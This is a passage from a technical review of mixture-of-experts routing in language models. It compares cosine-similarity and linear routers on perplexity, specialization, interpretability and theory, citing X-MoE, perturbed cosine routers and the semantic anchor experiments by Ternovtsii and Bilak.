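| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Standard route is the best of those tested | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
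| Probability under the standard route | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability under the best route | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |

The choice of experts hardly matters on confident tokens, since every route predicts the next token well. On fragile tokens, the best alternative route raised the next token's probability by 20.4 percentage points. The gap was smaller in the first layer (11.4 points) and the middle one (12.8), and in the last layers of three other models it ranged from 11.8 to 24.9. So it is not safe to explain a routing decision by saying that the chosen experts were the best for the token, even when the score is easy to read and the description of each expert is accurate.

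The gap overstates how badly the router chooses. Yoon and colleagues pick the best of 33 routes after seeing the answer, and the best of 33 varying results will usually beat a typical one. The standard route ranked in the top ten for 36.7% of fragile tokens, against about 30% by chance, so it looks more like an average route than a bad one. A fragile position may also have several good continuations, so a route that favours one other than the actual token is not necessarily worse. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may exaggerate the room for improvement where the actual token was a lucky sample.

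The result does fit the way routers learn, since training never tries the rejected experts. Load balancing doesn't make up for this, because it uses totals over many tokens and doesn't measure which other experts would have done better on a given one. To test whether a router could learn this, Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router in Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b to prefer sampled routes with lower loss. This slightly raised the chance of solving competition problems within a given number of attempts, at most of the numbers tested. On the Qwen model's original solutions, the new router picked the best route for 1.9% of fragile tokens, up from 0.6%. But the average probability of the correct continuation on fragile tokens fell from 37.5% to 35.0%, although the set of tokens counted as fragile also changed slightly. The retraining is therefore only modest evidence that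 the original router was failing to select better experts.

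## How cosine-similarity routing works and what it changes

A cosine router scores each expert by the angle between the token's hidden state and the expert's router vector, ignoring the lengths of both. With x for the hidden state and wᵢ for the router vector of expert i, as before, the score is

sᵢ = τ · cos(x, wᵢ) = τ · (wᵢ · x) / (|x| |wᵢ|)

Here |x| is the length of x, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The rest of the layer works as it does with a linear router.

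The multiplier τ is the temperature. Without it, a softmax would hardly separate the experts, because their cosines lie so close together. Suppose a layer has 256 experts, and a token points along one router vector and at right angles to the other 255. The softmax gives the matching expert a probability of about 1% at τ = 1 and about 99% at τ = 10. Because τ is positive and the same for every expert, changing it alters the mixing weights but not the order of the experts.

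Ternovtsii and Bilak learned τ during training in their model with semantic anchors, their name for router vectors. It settled near 9.7 whether it started at 5, 10 or 20. In their *Equifinality* experiments, they fixed τ at 30. Halving τ changed perplexity by 0.13 points, about half the standard deviation between training runs.

### Where cosine and linear routers disagree

The score of a linear router contains the same cosine:

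wᵢ · x = |x| |wᵢ| cos(x, wᵢ)

The length |x| is the same for every expert, so it can't affect their order. Given the same vectors, a cosine router and a linear router can therefore rank experts differently only if the router vectors differ in length. A cosine router selects the same experts as a linear router with all its router vectors rescaled to length 1.

For example, take the hidden state x = (3, 4), which has length 5, and two experts:

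| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Router vector | (2, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Length | 2 | 1 |
| Dot product with x | 6 | 5 |
| Cosine with x | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Softmax weight, linear router | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Softmax weight, cosine router, τ = 10 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Softmax weight, cosine router, τ = 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The token points exactly along expert 2's router vector, but the linear router ranks expert 1 first because expert 1's vector is twice as long. Expert 1's vector lies at 0° and expert 2's at 53°. The linear router switches from expert 1 to expert 2 only when the token's angle reaches 60°, which is past expert 2's own vector. The cosine router switches halfway between the two vectors, at 27°.

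A longer router vector lowers an expert's score when the token is at more than a right angle to it, because the score is then negative. The linear router behaves like a cosine router whose temperature, |x| |wᵢ|, varies with the token and the expert.

Differences in length between router vectors in trained models may well reflect how common each expert's tokens are. In *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees*, Chowdhury, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified model that the router vectors of experts for rarer tokens change less in length during training than those of experts for common tokens. The proof covers a single MoE layer fine-tuned to sort sequences into two classes, and it assumes expert choice, where each expert selects its tokens. Each expert ranks tokens only against one another, so the length of its vector can't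 affect which ones it selects. The proof therefore doesn't show that long vectors draw tokens away from other experts.

Chowdhury and colleagues also used the lengths of Mixtral's router vectors to decide which experts to store at higher numerical precision. The compressed model was about as accurate as with existing selection methods, which suggests that the lengths carry information about the experts. If the lengths partly reflect how common an expert's tokens are, a cosine router would have to represent that in another way, such as through the directions of its vectors or a separate bias.

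Dividing by the length of the hidden state shrinks every cosine toward zero when the token has a large component that the router ignores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick show, for a simplified balancing loss and small scores, that load balancing pushes a linear router to ignore a large component shared by all hidden states, since it would otherwise favour the same experts on every token. If we add a third entry of 12 to the example token and a third entry of 0 to both router vectors, the dot products are still 6 and 5, but the token's length rises from 5 to 13. In a cosine router, the cosines therefore fall from 0.6 and 1.0 to 0.23 and 0.38. Their order stays the same, but at τ = 10 the weight of expert 2 drops from 0.98 to 0.82. A low cosine can thus mean that the token has a large component irrelevant to the choice, even when the match is as good as before.

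Cosine routing also takes more computation. Ternovtsii and Bilak count about three times as many routing operations as for a linear router, but some of these rescale the router vectors, which only has to be done once after training ends. They estimate that cosine routing would take less than 0.5% of a layer's computation in a 10-billion-parameter model.

### Cosine routing in a smaller space

Some cosine routers shorten the hidden state before they compare it with anything. In *Equifinality*, Ternovtsii and Bilak multiply a hidden state of 1,024 entries by a learned matrix P, which produces a vector of 64 entries, and give each expert a router vector cᵢ of 64 entries and length 1. The score is

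sᵢ = τ · (cᵢ · Px) / |Px|

Moving the matrix to the other side of the dot product gives

cᵢ · Px = (Pᵀcᵢ) · x

Since |Px| is the same for every expert, this router ranks experts exactly as a linear router with the vectors Pᵀcᵢ would. These vectors span at most 64 dimensions, so at least 960 independent directions of the hidden state have no effect on the ranking. This can be useful, as in the example with the extra entry of 12, where a projection that keeps only the first two entries restores the cosines to 0.6 and 1.0.

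The projection can also bring back the advantage of longer router vectors. Suppose P doubles the first entry of x and leaves the second alone, and the router vectors are c₁ = (1, 0) and c₂ = (0, 1). The token (3, 4) becomes (6, 4), so the router picks expert 1. Without the projection, the cosines would be 0.6 and 0.8, and it would pick expert 2. The choice changes because, in the original space, expert 1's vector becomes (2, 0), which is twice as long as expert 2's. Equal lengths are guaranteed to stay equal only if the rows of P are equally long and at right angles, and ordinary training doesn't enforce this. Explaining why a projected cosine router chose an expert therefore requires examining P as well as the router vectors.

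The main advantage of a small routing space is that the router needs fewer parameters. Across eight layers, this router has 1.57 million, compared with 8.39 million for the linear one. *MoRE* (2026) also uses low-rank routing to reduce overhead in models with very many experts.

### Representation collapse and X-MoE

Cosine routing came into language models for reasons unrelated to readability. In *On the Representation Collapse of Sparse Mixture of Experts*, Chi, Dong and colleagues (2022) were worried that routers damage hidden states by reducing their variety, which they call representation collapse. This differs from routing collapse, in which a few experts receive most of the tokens.

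Their argument starts from how training changes the hidden state. The gradient reaches the earlier layers by several paths, and one of them goes through the router's score. The part of the gradient that takes this path has the form

Σ aⱼ wⱼ

where each aⱼ is a number that depends on the token and the loss. It is always a combination of router vectors, so with N experts it lies in a space of at most N dimensions. The model in their experiments had 32 experts and hidden states of 768 entries. Chi and colleagues infer that the hidden states drift towards this much smaller space, and that tokens sent to the same expert become more alike.

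This shows that there is a pull, but not how strong it is. The rest of the gradient passes through the experts and along the residual connection, where nothing confines it to those dimensions, and Chi and colleagues describe only a trend towards collapse. As *MoRE* points out, the argument also holds only if there are far fewer experts than entries in the hidden state. DeepSeek-V4-Pro meets this condition, but the small models in *Equifinality* don't, because they have as many experts as entries.

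Chi and colleagues' remedy, X-MoE, projects the hidden state to half as many dimensions as there are experts, here 16, and takes its cosine with a router vector of the same size. It then divides the cosine by a learned temperature, so a smaller temperature makes routing sharper. By the reasoning above, though, the gradient that passes through X-MoE's router lies in a space of at most 16 dimensions, even fewer than the 32 they objected to. They justify the projection by saying that it keeps the hidden state from interacting directly with the router vectors.

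Chi and colleagues also found that the length of a router vector affects training, though not the score. A training step of a given size turns a short vector further than a long one. With many experts and short vectors, the directions changed so fast that tokens kept switching experts. The researchers therefore held every router vector at a length of 0.1.

The X-MoE experiments used 12-layer models trained on text in 94 languages to fill in hidden words, with one expert per token. X-MoE, which routes by cosine similarity, reached a perplexity of 18.72 and the linear router 19.02, a gap of 0.016 nats. With a sigmoid instead of a softmax, X-MoE reached 19.12 and the linear router 19.59. On XTREME, a set of tests in many languages, the softmax versions averaged 65.3 with X-MoE and 63.8 with the linear router. The XTREME scores are averages over five fine-tuning runs, while each perplexity is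 a single value.

X-MoE differs from its baseline in more than the cosine. Chi and colleagues also froze its routers and experts during fine-tuning, and they tested the changes separately in the sigmoid version. The last two columns give accuracy on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and F1 on MLQA, a question-answering test:

| Projection | Cosine | Frozen in fine-tuning | XNLI | MLQA |
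|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 72.2 | 64.3 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 71.5 | 63.4 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 71.4 | 63.0 |
| No | No | Yes | 71.6 | 63.6 |
| No | No | No | 71.2 | 63.2 |

Cosine scoring and the projection improved on the frozen linear router only when combined, by 0.6 points on XNLI and 0.7 on MLQA. The bottom row has the same scores as the sigmoid baseline in the main comparison, so freezing accounts for part of the reported gain on these tests. These results are therefore much stronger evidence for X-MoE as a whole than for cosine scoring.

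Chi and colleagues found signs of less collapse with X-MoE. The spread of hidden states within groups, relative to the spread between groups, fell during training with the linear router and rose with X-MoE. After the first 15,000 steps, X-MoE also moved far fewer tokens to a different expert from one checkpoint to the next.

Later papers use "representation collapse" for other problems, which makes it hard to say whether cosine routing solved it. *SimSMoE* (2024) uses it to mean the experts become similar to one another. That paper lists X-MoE among several routing changes that have not fully solved the problem, and proposes acting directly on the experts' outputs.

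### Estimation rates and the perturbed cosine router

Nguyen, Akbarian and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Advantages of Perturbing Cosine Router in Mixture of Experts*, studied how much data it takes to learn a cosine router. They assume that the data come from a mixture of experts with a cosine router, plus random noise. They then analyze how fast the errors shrink as n grows when a model of the same kind is fitted to n examples by least squares. In this setting every expert runs on every input, with no top-k selection.

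The fitted model's predictions improve quickly with the number of training examples n, with an error of order √(log n / n). Nguyen and colleagues show that the error in recovering the router vectors and experts that produced the data can shrink much more slowly, more slowly than any power of 1/n and possibly as slowly as a power of 1/log n. Going from a thousand examples to a million only halves 1/log n but makes n^(−1/4) almost six times smaller. For interpretability, this would mean that a model can predict well long before its individual experts learn the right roles.

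The cause is that the length of a router vector has no effect. Multiplying wᵢ by any positive number leaves every cosine unchanged, so the parameters can change without changing the predictions, and the length can't be estimated from any amount of data. This also makes the result harder to interpret, because the proven bound adds errors in the router vectors to errors in the experts, and the simulations use combined errors too. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the experts are also slow to learn, but a combined error can't show how slow.

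Their repair is to add a small positive constant to each length:

sᵢ = (wᵢ · x) / ((|wᵢ| + δ₁)(|x| + δ₂))

The constants are called noise, although they are not random. The table shows how fast the error in recovering the experts can shrink when the fitted model has more experts than the true one. "Slow" means that the rate may be no better than a power of 1/log n. The other entries leave out logarithmic factors. ReLU experts, small neural networks that replace negative values with zero, are the closest to those in language models.

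| Router | Linear experts | Polynomial experts (degree 2 or more) | ReLU experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Slow | Slow | n^(−1/4) |
| Cosine | Slow | Slow | Slow |
| Perturbed cosine | Slow | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/4) |

For ReLU experts, then, the perturbed cosine router only matches the linear one. In simulations with eight ReLU experts, the combined error fell roughly as n^(−0.50) with the perturbed router and n^(−0.11) with the plain cosine router. When the fitted model had a ninth, unneeded expert, the rates were n^(−0.47) and n^(−0.05).

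The repair lets vector length affect the score again, at least a little. With both constants at 0.1, the scores in the earlier example are 0.56 for expert 1 and 0.89 for expert 2, so the router still chooses expert 2. But if expert 2's vector shrinks to (0.06, 0.08), its score falls to 0.49 and the router chooses expert 1, even though expert 2's vector still points in exactly the same direction as the token. The advantage of a longer vector is limited because the factor |wᵢ| / (|wᵢ| + δ₁) can never exceed 1, and the advantage nearly disappears when all the vectors are much longer than δ₁.

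The perturbed router improved language models only very slightly. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, it lowered perplexity from 38.02 to 37.86 in the larger of two models, a drop in loss of 0.004 nats. The gain was clearer on five sets of image-classification tasks, where average accuracy over three runs was 65.4% with a linear router, 66.7% with a cosine router and 68.4% with the perturbed version.

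Ternovtsii and Bilak suggest that their fixed temperature of 30 may serve a similar purpose to the added constants. But it can't remove the cause of the slow rates, because the length of the router vector still has no effect when every cosine is multiplied by 30. They also say the theory supports their finding that cosine and linear routers predict text almost equally well, because the predictions of both approach the truth at the same rate. However, each router approaches only the best model of its own kind at that rate, and those best models need not be equally good.

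### Are cosine scores easier to read?

Ternovtsii and Bilak claim that cosine routing is inherently inspectable, whereas understanding a linear gate takes further analysis. The best argument for this is the cosine's fixed scale. A cosine of 0.95 always means that two vectors point in nearly the same direction, while interpreting a dot product of 6 requires knowing their lengths. In an unprojected cosine router, the length of an expert's vector also can't affect whether the router selects it.

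Cosine routing was also more consistent across layers in their matched models. Router entropy, scaled so that 1 means an even spread over all experts, ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 across the four layers of the cosine model. In the linear model it ranged from 0.47 to 0.93, with routing far more concentrated in one layer than in the rest. They attribute the cosine model's consistency to the bounded scores and the temperature. A bound can't guarantee it, since at τ = 10 a cosine router can still give one expert a probability of 99%.

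What counts as a high score also depends on the number of dimensions, even though the scale is fixed. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d in magnitude, which is 0.04 for 512 dimensions and 0.125 for 64. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore very unusual in 512 dimensions but much less surprising in 64. The component shared by all tokens also changes what counts as high.

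The case against the claim is that a linear router has the same parts. It too has one vector per expert, and anyone with the model's parameters can calculate the cosine between that vector and a hidden state. The dot product is this cosine multiplied by the lengths of the two vectors, and the hidden state's length is the same for all experts. The reader therefore needs only one extra number per expert, the length of its router vector, which hardly makes a linear router opaque. The effect of these lengths in a given model can be tested by rescaling all the router vectors to length 1 and counting how many tokens change experts.

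Neither kind of vector has a built-in meaning in words. Ternovtsii and Bilak start their anchors as random vectors at right angles to one another and train them like any other parameter. They explain what an anchor stands for by listing the tokens its expert receives most often, which works equally well for a linear router. In their matched models, the experts were about equally coherent under both kinds of router.

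In their case study, they traced the sentence "The film was released in December 1995 and received positive reviews" through the first layer of a cosine model. The word "film" went mainly to an expert whose top tokens included "film" and "movie", with a weight of 0.95, and "December" went mainly to one that receives the names of months, with a weight of 0.74. But "positive" went mainly to an expert whose top tokens were "is", "Bell" and "Mah", with a weight of 0.81, and the rest of its weight went to the expert for months. The router's preference can be traced equally well for "film" and "positive", but the expert's top tokens suggest a reason only for "film".

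## Cosine and linear routing compared under the same training

A cosine router ignores the lengths of its router vectors, which a linear router can use, so a model with a cosine router might predict text worse. Testing this requires models that differ only in the router. Ternovtsii and Bilak trained such models in two studies, both at small scale. Two other teams have trained larger models with routers that rank experts by angle.

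### A claim about specialization, and its withdrawal

*Opening the Black Box* (Ternovtsii, 2025) introduced the cosine router with semantic anchors under the name Semantic Resonance Architecture. It compared this router with a linear one in 559-million-parameter models with four layers and 128 experts per layer, trained on WikiText-103. In one run of each, perplexity was 13.41 with the cosine router and 13.53 with the linear router, a loss difference of 0.009 nats. In the cosine model, 1.0% of experts were dead, compared with 14.8% in the linear model.

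Ternovtsii's main claim, about interpretability, was that experts behind a cosine router develop coherent specialties, while those behind a linear router develop noisy ones. The evidence was a list of top tokens for six experts from the cosine model (months, prepositions, first names and so on) and four from the linear model, one of which received "De", "than", "American" and "12". Ten experts out of 1,024 can't support a general claim, and Ternovtsii named the lack of a quantitative measure as a limitation.

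The cosine model's training also included a dispersion loss, which pushes the router vectors apart. The paper lists this loss only among the cosine model's settings. In shorter runs of the cosine model, removing the loss raised perplexity from 16.95 to 19.47. That effect is much larger than the gap between the routers, so the comparison provides little evidence about cosine scoring itself.

In 2026 Ternovtsii and Bilak revised the paper and withdrew the claim that cosine routing produces better specialization. They replaced the dispersion loss with a balancing loss that works for both routers, and trained each setup with three random seeds. They now say the advantage of cosine routing is that its decisions can be inspected and its routing patterns are more regular. The difference in the share of dead experts also disappeared, with 0–6% dead in the cosine models and 0–5% in the linear ones.

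### Twelve matched runs

The revised comparison uses models of about 295 million parameters, with four layers and 256 small experts per layer. Each model made eight passes over roughly 104 million tokens of WikiText-103. One training schedule starts with one expert per token and the other with two, and both end with four. They start with fewer because starting with several had left many experts dead in earlier tests. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over three seeds.

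| Experts per token | Cosine router | Linear router | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, then four | 12.57 ± 0.03 | 12.45 ± 0.03 | 0.010 nats in favour of linear |
| Two, then four | 12.52 ± 0.02 | 12.57 ± 0.02 | 0.004 nats in favour of cosine |

Which router does better depends on the schedule. On the first schedule, the linear router did better with all three seeds, but the difference narrowly missed significance at the 5% level. A paired t-test gave t = 4.29 (p = 0.050), and with only three pairs, t has to exceed 4.30. Ternovtsii and Bilak suggest that the phase with one expert per token affects the two routers differently, but they don't explain how. When each router is trained on its better schedule, the linear router leads by 0.07 points, or 0.006 nats.

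Even that small lead depends on when training stops, because the table lists the lowest validation perplexity each model reached during training. One cosine model on the first schedule finished at 12.97, about 0.4 points above its best value, and that rise is more than three times the gap between the routers. Ternovtsii and Bilak also report perplexity on a separate test text for one seed. There the cosine router had lower perplexity on both schedules, with 12.96 against 13.01 on the first and 12.89 against 13.18 on the second.

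They also trained one model of each kind on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, using the second schedule. The cosine router reached a perplexity of 44.88 and the linear router 45.44. At this level of perplexity, the 0.56-point gap is only 0.012 nats, though it looks large next to the others, and it comes from a single seed.

The cosine router needs three times as much arithmetic as the linear one, which is noticeable in models with experts this small. Ternovtsii and Bilak count 393,472 multiplications per token in each layer for cosine routing, compared with 1,048,576 for the four active experts together. Training ran at 1.0–1.9 steps per second with the cosine router and 1.8–1.9 with the linear one. In models with 128 experts, each four times as wide, both ran at about 3.0 steps per second.

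### The bandpass loss and other choices that mattered more

A balancing loss called the bandpass loss replaced the dispersion loss. Ternovtsii and Bilak had previously used a loss based on the variance of the experts' shares of the routing, which penalises any departure from equality. The bandpass loss sets a floor and a ceiling for each expert's share and penalises only the experts outside that range. With 128 experts, an even share is 0.0078, and the best version had a floor of 0.003 and a ceiling of 0.008. These limits penalise an expert with twice an even share but not one with half.

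The ceiling mattered more than the floor, and perplexity kept improving as the ceiling was lowered. It also protects unpopular experts, probably because if no expert may have more than 0.008 of the total, at least 125 experts must share it, and at most three of the 128 can be left with nothing. The ceiling is enforced only by a soft penalty, however, and the trained model still had 29 dead experts out of 512.

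In a like-for-like test, switching from the variance loss to the bandpass loss lowered perplexity from 13.28 to 13.04 and the number of dead experts from 46 to 29. The balancing statistics in both runs excluded padding tokens, which are fillers that bring short texts up to a standard length. Including them raised perplexity to 13.40 with the variance loss and 13.19 with the bandpass loss. Each figure appears to come from a single run.

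Ternovtsii and Bilak also credit the bandpass loss with lowering the linear router's perplexity from 12.76 to 12.45. But the model that scored 12.45 ended with four experts per token, while the one that scored 12.76 ended with two. In the cosine models, going from two experts to four alone lowered perplexity by the same 0.31 points, from 12.88 to 12.57. The extra active experts could therefore account for the whole improvement.

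Several other choices had a larger effect than the choice of router:

| Change | Perplexity | Gain in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Linear instead of cosine router (one expert, then four) | 12.57 → 12.45 | 0.010 |
| 256 experts per layer instead of 128 | 12.67 → 12.52 | 0.012 |
| Bandpass loss instead of variance loss | 13.28 → 13.04 | 0.018 |
| Running five experts instead of four after training | 12.61 → 12.36 | 0.020 |
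| Ending training with four experts per token instead of two | 12.88 → 12.57 | 0.024 |

Some of these gains require more memory or computation, whereas the choice of router hardly affects either. Still, anyone who compares a cosine model from one paper with a linear model from another will probably be measuring differences like these.

### Specialization under the two routers

The matched models also allow a fair test of the claim that Ternovtsii and Bilak withdrew. These are their measures for the first schedule, averaged over layers:

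| Measure | Better if | Cosine | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal cohesion | higher | 0.232 | 0.250 |
| External purity | higher | 0.362 | 0.361 |
| Normalised mutual information | higher | 0.515 | 0.512 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | higher | 0.808 | 0.805 |
| Normalised vocabulary entropy | lower | 0.330 | 0.366 |
| Routing coherence of split words | higher | 0.453 | 0.443 |

Most differences are tiny. The linear router is slightly ahead on internal cohesion, but, as noted earlier, that metric is an almost useless measure of how coherent an expert's tokens look to a reader. The two routers are nearly equal on external purity, mutual information and Jensen-Shannon divergence.

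The cosine router's clearest advantage is its lower vocabulary entropy, which means that each expert receives a narrower range of tokens. Its entropy is also lower on the second schedule, at 0.384 against 0.416 for the linear router. The schedule affects entropy more than the router does, since moving from the first schedule to the second raises it by 0.054 in the cosine model and 0.050 in the linear one. An engineer who wanted experts with narrow vocabularies would gain more by starting training with one expert per token than by changing the router.

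The cosine router was also slightly better at sending the pieces of a word to the same top expert. Ternovtsii and Bilak tested this with 100 words that the tokenizer splits into two to five pieces, placing each word in ten sentences. The cosine router led by one percentage point in the third of the four layers and by under three in the fourth, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference (p < 0.001). The linear router was marginally ahead in the first layer.

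The coherence ratings by three language models, described earlier, point the same way but are too close to call. These are the averages out of 10 for one cosine and one linear model:

| Judge | Cosine | Linear |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7.32 | 7.20 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex (OpenAI) | 6.86 | 6.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 5.95 | 5.76 |

None of the three differences is statistically significant (p > 0.10). If you drew one expert at random from each model, the cosine expert would be rated higher only 3 to 4 percentage points more often than the linear one. The judges disagree by up to 1.4 points on the same experts, which is several times the difference between the routers. The ratings also come from only one pair of trained models. With two other seeds and longer token lists, the difference ranged from 0.38 points in favour of linear to 0.25 in favour of cosine.

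The routers also didn't differ significantly in how their experts specialized. The judges classified roughly half of the experts as specializing in syntax, 18–37% as specializing in topic or meaning, and the rest as in between. The name "semantic anchor" is therefore misleading for many of the anchors.

### The example sentence

The sentence about a film released in December 1995 illustrates how much the anchors help a reader understand the routing. Besides "film" and "December", several words went to experts with an obvious connection. "Released" went mainly, with a weight of 0.89, to an expert whose top tokens are "recorded", "released" and "built". The router split "in" evenly between two experts for prepositions and sent "and" to two experts for conjunctions.

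The year "1995" went to two experts, neither of them for years or numbers. One has the top tokens "Tri", "cost" and "red", with a weight of 0.56, and the other has "national", "Pol" and an abbreviation of "international", with a weight of 0.44. "Reviews" went mainly to an expert whose top tokens are a hyphen, "und" and the percent sign. For "received", the main expert's top tokens are "Dr", "considered" and "season". Including "positive", the main expert makes no apparent sense for four of the eleven words, three of which carry much of what the sentence is about.

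Ternovtsii and Bilak describe the assignments as aligned with what the experts specialize in. They say, for example, that the verbs "was" and "received" share both of their experts, but in their table the two words share only the less important one. They traced the sentence through a cosine model only, so the trace can't show whether a linear router would have done better or worse. The trace also comes from the first layer, where routing depends most on the word itself and should be easiest to explain.

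### Sixty-two experiments with single-neuron experts

In *Equifinality*, Ternovtsii and Bilak tested whether elaborate ways of routing tokens improve a language model. Their main models have 76–84 million parameters and eight layers, each with 1,024 single-neuron experts. They trained these models for 50,000 steps on 1.64 billion tokens, about 14 passes over WikiText-103.

The five variants of the cosine router work in a space of 64 dimensions. Some run 12 experts at once, while others run a few experts, add their output to the token's vector, and route the token again.

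| Cosine variant | Perplexity, three seeds |
|---|---|
| 12 experts at once | 34.22 ± 0.25 |
| 12 experts at once, output scaled by a learned number | 34.10 ± 0.08 |
| Three rounds of four experts | 34.65 ± 0.03 |
| One to four rounds, depending on the layer | 34.60 ± 0.12 |
| Three rounds, each with its own projection | 34.05 ± 0.10 |

All 15 runs ended with a perplexity between 33.93 and 34.72, so repeated routing brought no benefit over running 12 experts at once. In the plain three-round model, the second round's update pointed in nearly the same direction as the first (a cosine of 0.805), so it mostly amplified the first. The variant with separate projections removed almost all of this overlap, but its perplexity was in the same range.

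The linear router reached a perplexity of 32.76, lower than any of the cosine runs. The best comparison is with the cosine run that used the same seed and also ran 12 experts at once, which reached 33.93. That is a gap of 1.17 points, or 0.035 nats. But the linear router has 5.3 times as many parameters as the cosine router. When Ternovtsii and Bilak widened the cosine router's space from 64 to 341 dimensions to match that count, its perplexity fell to 33.14, which closed two thirds of the gap and left 0.38 points, or about 1.2%.

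The remaining difference of 0.012 nats is close to the linear router's lead in the other study. However, it comes from only one run of each router, and the three runs of the 12-at-once variant, which differed only in seed, were 0.44 points apart. Another seed could easily halve or double the gap.

The parameter counts are also less closely matched than they look. A projection and a set of router vectors with 341 dimensions come to 5.6 million parameters over eight layers. The reported 8.38 million appears to include a third set of vectors for moving a token between rounds, which a single-round model doesn't need. The wider cosine router also still ignores at least 683 of the hidden state's 1,024 dimensions when it ranks experts, by the derivation given earlier, while the linear router can use all of them. Some or all of the last 1.2% may therefore come from the projection rather than from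 the use of angles.

### What the equivalence test establishes

Ternovtsii and Bilak say that the five cosine variants are statistically equivalent. An ordinary significance test can't show this, because a non-significant difference may only reflect too little data. They used two one-sided tests instead. The researcher chooses a margin δ, below which a difference counts as negligible, and tests whether the data rule out a difference of δ or more in either direction. Two models pass if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely between −δ and +δ.

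The result depends on the margin. All ten pairs of variants passed with δ = 0.03 nats, or about one point of perplexity at this level, but only five passed with δ = 0.02. The pair closest to failing at 0.03 was 12 experts at once and three rounds of four, which differed by 0.023 nats with an interval from 0.017 to 0.030. It passed only because an interval that reaches the margin still counts as inside it.

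Ternovtsii and Bilak defend the margin as larger than the difference between two seeds (0.013 nats) and smaller than the linear router's lead over the best cosine variant (0.033 nats on the test text). Both numbers come from the same experiments, so the margin wasn't an independent standard set in advance. They also describe the linear router as clearly outside the range. The interval for its lead over the 64-dimensional cosine router is 0.025 to 0.041 nats, which shows that the linear router predicts better, but not that the difference exceeds 0.03 nats.

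A margin of 0.03 nats is wide for judging how much accuracy readable routing loses, because it is larger than every gap between cosine and linear routing in the anchor study. The intervals come from resampling batches of validation text, so they reflect the choice of text but not the variation between training runs. By the same method, two seeds of the same variant differed significantly. The averages over three seeds span 0.60 points, about five times the typical variation between seeds, so the variants probably do differ slightly. The test supports only the conclusion that the differences among these cosine routers are at most about 3% in perplexity.

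### Routing without learning

Two further experiments used routers that were not trained. In the first, the router vectors and the projection kept their random starting values. Perplexity was 35.03, against 33.93 for the learned cosine router, which is 0.032 nats worse. In the second, a fixed hash rule assigned the experts. Ternovtsii and Bilak describe this rule as based on position, whereas hash routing usually looks up the word. Perplexity was 36.04, or 0.060 nats worse than the learned cosine router. Using a learned router but running only the single best expert gave a similar perplexity of 36.14. Each of these three variants was run only once.

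The frozen random router compares each hidden state with fixed vectors, so similar tokens still tend to go to the same experts, and the rest of the network can adapt to the assignment. The hash rule's result is harder to explain, because the rule ignores the content of the token yet raises perplexity by only about 6%. Setting all the experts' outputs to zero raised perplexity from 33.9 to 494.5, so the experts themselves clearly matter.

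These results suggest that even severe restrictions on the router reduce accuracy only slightly, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to make routers readable. But they also make the explanations less valuable, because if a model with random assignment predicts text almost as well as one with learned assignment, the reason a token went to a particular expert explains little about why the model predicted the next word correctly.

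Whether this holds in larger models is uncertain. When 12 single-neuron experts run at a time, each routing choice has little influence. A bad choice could do more damage in a model that runs one or two large experts per token. Ternovtsii and Bilak acknowledge that their finding may not extend to models with a few full-sized experts.

Repeated training data also limit the comparison. After about 14 passes over the same articles, training loss was around 0.13 nats lower than validation loss for the 12-at-once variant. Ternovtsii and Bilak argue that memorisation affects all variants equally and so cancels out. That is plausible among the cosine variants, which have similar routers, but less certain for a linear router with several times as many parameters. They repeated the experiment on OpenWebText with three seeds and found a gap of only 0.03 points, but they compared two cosine variants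 and not the linear router. Validation loss on WikiText-103 was also still falling, by about 0.013 nats over the last 10,000 steps, as much as the gap between the routers at equal parameters.

Despite its better perplexity, the linear router did no better than the three cosine variants tested on question-answering and common-sense tasks. However, all the models scored near chance, about 25% on a test with four options and 50% on one with two, so these tasks were unlikely to reveal a difference.

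### Larger models from other teams

Xiros, Damianos and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Magnitude*, trained models large enough to score somewhat above chance on several such tasks. They compared a new router of their own with several others, including a linear router and their reproduction of X-MoE, the projected cosine router. All the models had eight experts per layer and were trained on 30 billion tokens of The Pile, a large and varied text collection. The table shows average accuracy over nine tasks, in per cent. The last column, calculated from their results, gives the average without BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

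| Total parameters | Experts per token | X-MoE | Linear | X-MoE minus linear | Without BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 777 million | 1 | 40.54 | 41.56 | −1.02 | −0.59 |
| 777 million | 2 | 42.05 | 41.78 | +0.27 | −0.32 |
| 2.58 billion | 1 | 45.02 | 44.20 | +0.82 | +0.08 |

Most of the cosine router's apparent improvement with scale comes from BoolQ, where it was 4 points behind the linear router in the first comparison and 5 and 7 points ahead in the others. On the remaining eight tasks, the two routers are within 0.6 points of each other in every comparison, and the linear router leads in two of the three. Xiros and colleagues tested whether their own router's gains over the others were statistically significant, but this doesn't settle whether X-MoE and the linear router differ. X-MoE also combines the cosine with a projection, so these results can't isolate the effect of cosine scoring.

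Another of their experiments offers a closer comparison. Their own router rescales vectors to length 1 before comparing each token with a running average of all tokens. Removing the rescaling lowered average accuracy from 42.23% to 42.04%, a very small change for a single run.

The largest relevant experiment is a secondary one in *Redesign Mixture-of-Experts Routers with Manifold Power Iteration* (2026), in which Wu, Lv and colleagues tried to make each router vector reflect its expert's weights. At every training step, they multiply the vector by the expert's weights, which turns it towards the input direction that the expert's first matrix amplifies most, and then rescale it to a fixed length. To check how much the rescaling contributed, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens with the rescaling alone.

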